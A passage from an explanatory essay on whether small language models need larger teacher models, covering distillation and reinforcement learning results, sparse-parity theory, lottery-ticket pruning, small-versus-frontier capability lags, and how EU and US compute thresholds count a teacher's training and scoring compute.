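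Cai and colleagues added a very small amount of teaching to reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Their method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve, trains the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applies reinforcement learning to a suitable range of problems. After three rounds, the share solved was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. The choice of problems may account for some of this gain.

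Their result suggests that reinforcement learning alone often runs out of useful feedback, but that a few examples can restart it. It doesn't show that the examples have to come from a larger model. The method used only about 60 examples, at 20 per round, which mathematicians could write by hand. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the debate as unresolved, but reports some agreement that reinforcement learning is most likely to add new abilities near the edge of what the base model can do.

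### What a teacher saves

Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025) compares two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a teacher's text. The model initially scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation from an existing teacher raised it to 74.4% and took about 1,800 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth as many.

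Alibaba also gave the models 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning didn't increase the share of AIME problems they solved, while on-policy distillation increased it by about one problem on each of two 30-problem tests. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' results, but a difference of one problem could easily be due to chance.

Thinking Machines Lab's reproduction of the recipe also used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model first reached 60% on AIME 2024 by training on a teacher's finished text. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The laboratory estimated that reaching 70% by training on more of the teacher's text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the compute used to write the text is included. This estimate compares two kinds of distillation, so it doesn't independently confirm Alibaba's tenfold saving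 over reinforcement learning.

In both projects, the model had already learned from a teacher before the comparison began, so the results can't show whether a small model could have reached the same scores without one. Neither project counted the compute used to train the teacher. Reinforcement learning was still improving Alibaba's small model, but it used much more compute than learning from the teacher did.

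### A comparison with equal budgets

Busbridge and colleagues have shown how to run a fair comparison for text prediction. For reasoning, the clean test described earlier would have to give both routes the same total compute:

direct route = 6 × N × D₁ + R₁

teacher route = 6 × M × D₂ + R₂ + 2 × M × X + 6 × N × (D₃ + X)

In the direct route, the small model has N parameters, trains on D₁ tokens and then uses R₁ FLOP for reinforcement learning. In the teacher route, a teacher with M parameters trains on D₂ tokens, uses R₂ FLOP for reinforcement learning and generates X tokens of reasoning traces. A small model that has trained on D₃ tokens then learns from the traces.

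Training a teacher with 14 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens would alone take 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base. The same compute could train a model with 3 billion parameters on about 4.7 trillion tokens. The budget would have to be large enough for the teacher to learn the capability it is meant to pass on.

Researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several budgets and test the models with one attempt and with many attempts per problem. If the directly trained model did worse than the distilled model at small budgets but matched it at larger ones, as happens in text prediction, the teacher would only save compute. If the directly trained model stopped improving while the distilled model continued to get better, the teacher would be necessary in practice, at least with current training methods. Researchers could also train a third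 small model on a few dozen solutions written by people. If it matched the distilled model, small models would need examples of good reasoning, but not a larger model to write them.

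## Why finding a solution may take a bigger network than holding it

A solution can be short enough for a small network to hold and still take a lot of computation to find. Theorists study this with a puzzle called sparse parity. Each example is a string of, say, 50 bits, and its label depends on only three of them. The label is "odd" if one or all three of those bits are 1, and "even" otherwise. The learner sees labelled examples and has to work out which three bits matter.

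The solution is just three positions, which take about 14 bits of information to record. But there are

(50 × 49 × 48) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 19,600

ways to choose them. The gap widens quickly in bigger puzzles. If 10 bits out of 1,000 matter, 78 bits of information are enough to record the answer, but there are 2.6 × 10²³ candidates.

The puzzle is hard because a learner that has identified two of the three bits still predicts the label correctly only half the time, no better than guessing. If every label is correct, a computer can find the answer quickly by solving a set of equations. But researchers believe that if even a few labels are wrong, the number of operations any method needs grows roughly as fast as the number of candidates.

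### How training finds the three bits

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on such puzzles. Accuracy typically stayed near 50% for most of training, then jumped to 100%. On small puzzles, the number of steps came close to the theoretical minimum for this kind of training.

Barak and colleagues found that training makes steady progress that the accuracy doesn't show. Each step adjusts the parameters for the relevant bits very slightly differently from those for the other bits, and these differences add up until they are large enough to change the network's predictions. If the networks were guessing blindly, some would have succeeded almost at once, but none did in a million runs.

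Some of the networks had only as many neurons (a network's basic computing units) as there were relevant bits, which is the minimum for an ordinary design. They also learned the puzzles, but less reliably, and they needed at least 16 examples per step. In this case, a network barely big enough to hold the solution could also find it without a teacher.

### Width as parallel search

A larger network can still find the solution faster. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) treats a network's width, the number of neurons in a layer, as the number of searches it runs in parallel. Neurons start with random parameters, so a wider network is more likely to have a few that start close to the solution.

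Suppose each neuron starts with connections to 10 of the 50 inputs, chosen at random. The chance that these include all three relevant bits is

(10 × 9 × 8) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.6%

The chance of having at least one such lucky neuron is 6% for a network with 10 neurons and 99.8% for one with 1,000. The lucky neuron has to pick out three bits from 10 instead of 50, so by the scaling in Edelman and colleagues' analysis, it needs about a twenty-fifth as many examples.

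But a developer could also train 100 separate networks with 10 neurons each and keep the best, which gives the same number of chances. Edelman and colleagues prove a limit that reflects this trade-off. Leaving out some technical factors, training can succeed only if

parameters × training steps × examples / chance of success > ½ × number of candidates

The right-hand side is 9,800 for 3 bits out of 50, which almost any network can reach, but 1.3 × 10²³ for 10 bits out of 1,000. A developer can reach the limit with a bigger network, longer training, more data, or many restarts that each have a low chance of success.

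Edelman and colleagues tested the trade-off in about 200,000 training runs, varying the networks from 10 to 100,000 neurons and the training sets from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and steps. Width also generally helped on 16 sets of real tabular data, though the researchers call those tests preliminary.

One suggestion is to treat model size, training steps and restarts as a single resource, total FLOP. On this view, discovering a capability takes a certain amount of search, and a large model is only one way to do it. But more steps or restarts don't always make up for a smaller model. When examples were scarce, only wide networks succeeded reliably, so a developer who is running out of good text has a reason to prefer a large model. Sparse parity is also a deliberate worst case, since most real tasks reward a partly correct solution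 and it does not.

### What a teacher adds

Once a network has solved the puzzle, copying its solution is easy. You can give it any string of 50 bits, then flip one bit at a time and see whether the output changes. The three bits that change the output are the solution, and finding them takes 51 runs of the network. With 1,000 bits it takes 1,001 runs, no matter how many of the bits affect the output.

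Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proves a general version of this. Learning any function that depends on *k* out of *d* bits from noisy data probably takes at least on the order of *dᵏ* operations. Extracting it from a trained network takes time proportional to a fixed power of *d*, the same for every *k*, multiplied by a factor that depends only on *k*. He calls this approach "Learn first, distill later" and describes a large institution training a model that smaller institutions then distil with far fewer resources.

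He also proves that when a student can match its teacher exactly, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on how complicated the models are, although finding the match may still take a lot of computation. This guarantee doesn't hold when the student can only approximate the teacher, and in some such cases no finite number of examples is enough to find the best approximation. Small language models can probably only approximate their teachers, since they can't store all the facts that their teachers do.

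The saving in the bit-flipping example comes from choosing which strings the teacher labels. If a perfect teacher labels only random strings, its labels match those already in the data, and the student has to do the original search again. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, avoided this problem by using copies of the teacher saved partway through its training.

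In the puzzle, only 6 of 100 bits were relevant, so there were about 1.2 billion possible sets of six. The teacher had 50,000 neurons per layer and the student had 100. The teacher's accuracy jumped after about 10 million training steps. During the jump, its answers were partly wrong and depended on each of the six relevant bits separately. A student learning from those answers could search for each relevant bit on its own among 100 candidates, instead of searching for all six at once.

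Students reached 100% accuracy when they learned first from a copy of the teacher saved in the middle of the jump and then from the finished teacher. Copies from the beginning or end of the jump didn't help. Panigrahi and colleagues also prove an advantage for a simplified version of the training. If the number of input bits doubles but the answer still depends on only six of them, the number of examples needed grows about 4 times for a student with the half-trained copy and about 32 times for a student with only the correct labels. Using a nearly perfect teacher in place of the half-trained copy doesn't give the same advantage.

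Panigrahi and colleagues found a similar but smaller benefit in small language models trained on Wikipedia and books. There, the half-trained teacher relied mostly on neighbouring words, which are easier to learn from than long passages. A reasoning trace might help a student similarly, by replacing one long search with several short ones. But the experiments trained students on the teacher's probabilities, and they leave training on generated text for future work.

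Such steps can also come from changing the inputs. Panigrahi and colleagues cite work by Abbe and others in which this helped to reveal the relevant bits. Suppose that, in the puzzle with three relevant bits, each bit is 1 only 5% of the time. When a relevant bit is 1, the other two are usually 0, so the label is "odd" about 90% of the time. When an irrelevant bit is 1, the label is "odd" only about 14% of the time. The learner can use this difference to find the relevant bits one by one, without a teacher. For a small model, well-chosen easy examples might therefore replace some of what a larger model provides.

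### The pruning dispute

Pruning gives a more direct test of whether a network must be large while it learns. Developers train a large network, remove the parameters that seem to matter least, and often train the remaining network a little more. Pruning can remove over 90% of a network's parameters without reducing its accuracy. But when researchers trained the same small networks from scratch, they usually got worse results.

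One possible explanation is that a large network with random starting values contains small subnetworks whose values happen to suit training. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed this in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* and called these subnetworks "winning tickets". To find one, they trained a network, removed the parameters closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values, and trained the remaining small network alone.

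In a network with 266,000 parameters that recognised handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the parameters learned faster and was slightly more accurate than the full network. Even a ticket with 3.6% did as well as the full network. When the researchers gave the 21% ticket new random starting values, it took 2.5 times as long to learn and was half a percentage point less accurate, so its performance depended on its original starting values as well as its shape.

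Frankle and Carbin conjectured, but did not test, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible "tickets", meaning subnetworks that can train well on their own from their initial weights. Edelman and colleagues later gave a similar account of width. The conjecture would also explain why a small network can hold a solution that it would rarely find from a random start.

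Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) challenged this picture in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. They reset pruned image classifiers to new random values and trained them from scratch for longer, usually with as much computation as the large network had used. When pruning had removed whole channels or layers, the retrained networks did about as well as the pruned ones or better, so a large network wasn't needed as long as the small one got enough training. For example, one pruned classifier scored 72.6% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the same design trained from scratch scored 73.0%.

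The exception was pruning that removed individual parameters scattered through the network. In those cases, training from scratch usually gave lower accuracy on ImageNet than the pruned network had, such as 74.9% compared with 76.1% in one case. Liu and colleagues also tested winning tickets on smaller photographs. The tickets helped when training adjusted the parameters in small steps, but not with the larger steps that were standard and gave better results overall.

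Early evidence from language models favoured starting large. In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes to fill in missing words, each for the same time, about 12 days. Larger models took longer per training step but needed so many fewer steps that, up to a point, they learned faster overall. They also lost less accuracy when the researchers removed parameters or stored each one with fewer bits. For most memory budgets, the best model was a large one compressed heavily.

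That experiment compared models trained for the same time, and didn't ask whether small ones would catch up with more. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, did. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its parameters in several ways, and trained the result on another 50 billion. For comparison, they trained the same small designs from scratch on 50 billion or on all 250 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on eight tests (in %):

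| What the pruning removed | Pruned model | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Channels (Minitron-width) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Channels (FLAP) | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Individual parameters (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

When both methods used 50 billion tokens, pruning always beat training from scratch, though its lead almost vanished when the researchers removed about 80% of the parameters. With 250 billion tokens, training from scratch won in the first two rows and lost narrowly in the others. Xu and colleagues conclude that starting from a large model gives a benefit that more text can't fully replace, but only when pruning selects individual parameters.

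I doubt the table shows this much, because the researchers matched tokens rather than compute. By the usual formula, training the large model and then the pruned one took about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, while training the small model on 250 billion tokens took 0.7 × 10²². With as much compute as the other two, the small model could have trained on about 400 billion tokens, which might have closed a gap of a point or so.

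A model can also shrink during training. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) gradually removed up to 80% of the prunable parameters from small language models, and found that the final loss depended on the average number of parameters over the run. If a model starts with 1 billion parameters, ends with 200 million and averages 500 million (invented figures), it ends up about as good as a model that had 500 million throughout, and takes the same compute to train. So a network that was larger earlier in training can hold more than its final size would suggest. But the study compared these models with models of the same average size, not with models that had the final size throughout and trained for longer.

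The lottery ticket idea has survived in a weaker form. According to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), researchers found tickets in larger networks, including Transformers, by resetting parameters to their values from early in training rather than from the start. The large network therefore has to do some learning first. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) suggests that this early training matters because it determines which parameters should be positive and which negative. The paper also says that training such sparse networks from scratch is still hard.

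Nobody has a practical way to identify a ticket before training the large network, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025). Finding one afterwards also takes a lot of computation. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining parameters, getting down to 3.6% of the original parameters takes about 15 rounds of training. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still lists this computation as the method's main drawback.

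Given enough training, small networks of an ordinary design often match pruned ones, so starting with a large network mostly saves training time. The case for starting large is stronger when pruning leaves a scattered set of individual parameters. But on ordinary hardware, those pruned networks run barely faster than the original, so they matter less to developers who want a cheap model.

### Learning by trial and error

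The search looks different in reinforcement learning because the language model starts with what it learned from text. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a random subset of such a model's parameters is enough for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as long as the subset isn't too small. Finding the right subnetwork therefore doesn't seem to be the difficulty at this stage, but the model still has to come across correct solutions.

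In DeepSeek's method, a batch of 16 attempts is useful only if some succeed and some fail. The stronger model, with a 5% success rate, gets a useful batch about 56% of the time, or one for every 29 attempts on average. The weaker model, with a 0.05% success rate, gets one only about 0.8% of the time, or one for every 2,000 attempts.

Longer training can make up for this difference. The weaker model needs about 70 times as many attempts, but if it has a seventieth of the parameters and its attempts are equally long, the total compute is about the same. The same is true in sparse parity, where many small searches can replace one large one. Longer training stops being practical when successes are extremely rare. If one attempt in a billion succeeded, a run of about 5 million attempts, like DeepSeek's, would have only a 0.5% chance of producing a success.

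Easier problems can help much more than extra attempts. If a model gets each of a problem's four steps right 15% of the time, independently, it solves the whole problem about 0.05% of the time. When it practises the steps as separate problems, about 93% of batches are useful. Once practice has raised its success on each step to 47%, it solves the whole problem about 5% of the time and can start learning from it directly.

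These figures are only illustrative, but some of the earlier results fit them. The 4-billion-parameter model initially solved none of its programming puzzles, but it learned to solve them once training rewarded partly correct programs. A low starting success rate may also partly explain why DeepSeek's runs on 7- and 16-billion-parameter models failed, while better-prepared models of similar size improved.

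The approach depends on easier problems that lead up to the hard ones, and on a way to check the answers to all of them. School and competition mathematics offer plenty of both, because people have written graded exercises for generations. In research, the useful easier problems are often unknown until someone has solved the hard one. A developer could ask a larger model to propose them, but the small model would then depend on a larger one again.

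## How long small models trail large ones

If a capability takes more compute to discover than to run, it should appear first in a large model and reach small ones after a delay. Several organisations measure delays between models, including how long small models trail large ones, how long freely downloadable models trail those their developers keep private, and how long one company or country trails another. Only the first delay bears directly on whether discovering capabilities requires large models. It is also the hardest to measure, because developers announce release dates but often keep model sizes secret.

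### What fits on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far models that run on a single gaming graphics card trail the best models of any size. The card's memory sets the limit. Nvidia's RTX 5090 holds 29.8 GiB (gigabytes in binary units). Epoch set aside 6.6 GiB for keeping track of about 8,000 tokens of text and 2 GiB for other software, and assumed that each parameter takes 0.54 bytes in compressed form. That leaves room for

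(29.8 − 6.6 − 2.0) GiB / 0.54 bytes ≈ 42 billion parameters

and Epoch used a limit of 40 billion. For the previous card, the RTX 4090, it used 28 billion.

Epoch then fitted one straight line to the record scores of models under the limit and another to the overall records, and measured the average gap between them in months. The small models trailed by 7.4 months on GPQA, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam) and 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. On LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, they trailed by 12.4 months. For example, GPT-4 had an Arena score of 1,275 in June 2023, and Google's Gemma 2 27B passed it a year later with 1,286.

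The Arena figure may be more realistic, since Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. The memory estimate is also generous for reasoning models, which can write 20,000 tokens per answer. Keeping track of that much text takes about 15 GiB of memory, which would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters.

This series comes closest to comparing small models with large ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. All the small models have open weights, unlike most of the record holders. Some record holders are also smaller versions of other models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 77% on GPQA in January 2025, two points more than o1 had scored the month before.

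Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject up to October 2026, includes no newer edition of the estimate. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* has later figures, but they measure the rate of progress rather than the lag. The top score among models that run on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in 24 months. However, "runs on a laptop" is a loose standard. GLM-4.6, one of the models listed, takes about 110 GB even after heavy compression, more than three times the memory of the gaming card, and scores 33, while Gemma 4 26B takes 14 GB and scores 31.

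### Capability per parameter

Another approach is to ask how many parameters a given score requires, and how fast that number falls. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model actually has

A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3, which is the reference model's size divided by its own. To estimate the matching reference size, the researchers trained small reference models of several sizes and fitted a law for how the loss on test answers falls with parameters and training tokens. They then fitted a second curve from loss to test score, using stronger models because the small ones scored little better than chance. Finally, they used both curves in reverse, going from a model's test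 score to a loss, and from that loss to the size a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to match the score.

Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, from 2024, had densities of about 3. The highest density at any time grew by about 0.73% a day, so it doubled every

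ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days

The later journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. If that pace held, a model one hundredth the size of an earlier one could match it after about 23 months.

But smaller models don't necessarily take less compute to train. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the increase in density to larger and better training datasets. Llama 1, for example, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Because the reference models' size is always calculated for 1 trillion tokens, a developer can raise a model's density just by training it on more tokens. The law is therefore of little use for estimating the total compute needed to discover a capability.

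If small models improved mainly by learning from larger ones, distilled models should be unusually dense. Xiao and colleagues compared five distilled models, some of them also pruned, with the larger models they came from. Only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. They suspect that the others had too little training. This is weak evidence against the distillation explanation, because a distilled model can be less dense than its original and still be better than the same small model would have been without distillation.

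The main objection to the law is that it describes five benchmarks, not capability in general. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers tune models for benchmarks and that test questions may have leaked into training data. In Li's test of obscure facts, described earlier, knowledge per parameter did not grow significantly. Li concludes that newer models use parameters more efficiently for language and procedures, but not for storing facts. If so, the lag between large and small models varies by task. It may be a few months for competition mathematics, but a small model may never catch up on obscure facts.

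### Open-weight models behind closed ones

The most widely available figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, they found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

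This is a lenient test, because the open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. If it must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch separately estimates the leading models have gained since September 2024. Epoch AI's previous edition, from October 2025, found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

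The lag looks shorter for new models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model was 9 points ahead of both. Epoch thinks its own figure may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

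The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months before. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

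AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. But V4-Pro's lag on the network attack was more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model in hacking even when it came out. The tests also show open models catching up only with closed models from before April 2026, when two new closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but well behind the strongest closed US models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

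None of this measures how soon small models catch up, because many of the leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. If a model that large matches last winter's best closed model, we still don't know whether a laptop could run anything comparable.

Comparisons between countries measure a different lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. This lag partly overlaps with the one between open and closed models, because many Chinese developers release their models' parameters. But Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and OpenAI has released some open-weight models. Which company leads can also depend on the test. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it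 by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

### Large and small models from one company

Comparing models that one company released at about the same time removes many of the differences in data and methods. Epoch AI has scored a few such pairs. The last column of the table converts each gap in scores into months, at 14 points a year.

| Larger model (ECI score) | Smaller model (ECI score) | Days between releases | Gap in points | Months of progress |
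| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B (146.1) | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B (144.9) | 9 | 1.2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-5 mini (145.6) | 0 | 4.4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (156.1) | GPT-5.4 mini (148.7) | 12 | 7.4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 (156.1) | GPT-5.4 nano (146.2) | 12 | 9.9 | 8 |

Alibaba's smaller model has about an eleventh of the parameters of the larger one, and their scores are so close that the difference could be due to chance. The scores are uncertain by several points either way, so the apparent widening of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 may also be due to chance. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, and their names and prices don't reliably indicate size.

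Prices fall partly for reasons unrelated to model size. Xiao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-level performance cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022 and $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold drop in 20 months. If capability density doubled every 3.3 months, smaller models would account for about a 67-fold drop, leaving another factor of four for better software and other causes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes this to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Prices also vary widely between developers. AISI estimates that a test run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

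A small gap also doesn't show that the larger model taught the smaller one. A company can train both on the same data with the same methods, and may finish the smaller one first. Epoch's Anson Ho describes OpenAI's mini models as distilled, and infers from their speed that they may have several times fewer parameters than the originals. But companies can also produce a strong mid-sized model in other ways. Amodei, for example, has denied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a larger teacher.

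### How later models catch up

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. Ho doubts that they invent faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Copying methods helps, but the leaders can copy too. He therefore considers distillation the most promising of the three.

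Ho's evidence for how much compute distillation saves is admittedly patchy. On GPQA, models distilled from R1 matched the scores of models trained with several times as much compute, while on MATH they matched models trained with hundreds of times as much or more. This difference suggests that the gain is partly specific to the benchmark. Olmo 3, an open model family, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. From cases like these, Ho guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

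Ho also expects a limit to how far students can shrink and still keep their teachers' capabilities. He would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size kept the same broad set. R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% on GPQA, while its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%. The drop on MATH was smaller, from 94.3% to 83.9%.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 on Epoch's index in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi's training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and guesses that GPT-5's took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. Epoch AI separately estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. Over the 5.7 months between the two releases, that general progress would save a factor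 of

6^(5.7/12) ≈ 2.3

which leaves a factor of about five to explain. Distillation could account for it, but so could an error in the guess about GPT-5 or unusually efficient engineering at Moonshot. The yearly factor of six may also include some distillation already.

Developers can catch up quickly without distillation. Ho cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came fairly close to its accuracy within seven months, about as long as many of the lags above. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and much of what helped them may have been knowing that the approach worked.

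Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that distillation explains less of Chinese companies' progress than many people in Washington believe, and that stopping it would slow but not stop them. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. His article is an opinion piece, and he measures none of this. He also reports a White House adviser's claim that Moonshot built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model for Kimi K3, but notes that the evidence for such accusations has so far come from the companies whose models were allegedly copied.

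### Necessity or habit

We can't tell from the length of the lag whether small models could have reached a capability without a large one. We would expect a six-month lag if they couldn't, but also if companies simply tried their newest methods on their biggest models first.

Companies also may not release models in the order they develop them. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025 and the full o3 in April, but it had already announced o3 in December 2024 and could have used it to help train o3-mini. A small model that appears to lead may therefore have learned from a larger one that its developer hasn't released.

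The equal-budget comparison described earlier, between small models with and without a teacher, would be more informative. If large models are needed to discover capabilities, small models without a teacher should fall further behind those with one as tasks get harder. Large models might instead lead only because companies usually give them new methods first and more compute. In that case, if a company gave a small model its newest methods first and as much total compute as it would have given a large one, a new capability should sometimes appear in the small model first.

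Models that companies withhold from the public offer another test of whether small models need large models' outputs to catch up. If outside developers' small models took much longer to match a withheld model than a released one, access to the released model's outputs probably mattered. If they took about as long, they didn't need the withheld model's outputs, though they could still have learned from other large models. Epoch's tables give each model's release date and sometimes its size or training compute, but they don't show which small models were trained on a larger model's outputs.

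## What compute rules count when one model is trained on another's output

Laws in the European Union, California and New York impose extra duties on developers whose models took more than a certain amount of compute to train. For a student model, that amount depends heavily on whether developers have to include the compute used to train its teacher.

Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. A developer then trains a student with 8 billion parameters to match the teacher's probabilities on 1 trillion tokens. By the usual rules of thumb, the three steps take

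training the teacher: 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

scoring the student's text with the teacher: 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion = 8 × 10²³ FLOP

training the student: 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP

The EU uses 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model is "general-purpose" and presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk". California and New York call a model "frontier" above 10²⁶. The table shows which of these thresholds the student exceeds.

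| Compute included | Total FLOP | 10²³ (EU) | 10²⁵ (EU) | 10²⁶ (California, New York) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10²² | Below | Below | Below |
| Training the student and scoring | 8.5 × 10²³ | Above | Below | Below |
| All three steps | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | Above | Above | Below |

The largest total is nearly 800 times the smallest. The teacher would have had to train on about 41 trillion tokens for the student to pass 10²⁶ as well.

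### The European rules

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The company that puts such a model on the market must assess its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. According to one of the Act's explanatory recitals, cumulative compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

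Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate training text that isn't public, even if some of that text was discarded. If a teacher model generates 100 answers and the student trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

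The guidelines explicitly exclude the compute used to train the teacher model. They also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell this data from other public text.

The guidelines don't mention using a teacher model to score existing text, but the general rule seems to cover it. If so, the example student's total counted toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would be 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the limit.

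The 10²³ test uses a narrower count. It applies to models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video, and includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The most natural reading excludes the teacher's scoring, which puts the student below the threshold at 4.8 × 10²². One could argue that computing the teacher's probabilities does contribute directly, because they are used in the student's loss. But the 10²³ figure is only indicative, and the Commission also treats a model below it as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. A good 8-billion-parameter student might well qualify.

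The Commission changed its position while writing the guidelines. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) proposed a general-purpose threshold of 10²² FLOP, which the example student would have met. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, responded that it was unclear how far distillation counted. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, read the draft as including the teacher's training compute, which the final version leaves out.

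Under the final version, a developer must add another model's training compute if the new model starts from that model's parameters, but not if it only learns from that model's outputs. Mistral's small models, for example, began as cut-down copies of their teacher. If the example student started that way, its total would apparently be 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the EU would presume systemic risk. If it started from random parameters and learned only from the teacher's probabilities, its total would be 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, even if it ended up just as capable.

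Counting the teacher's output also makes little difference when the student learns from reasoning traces. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so writing that much text would take

2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

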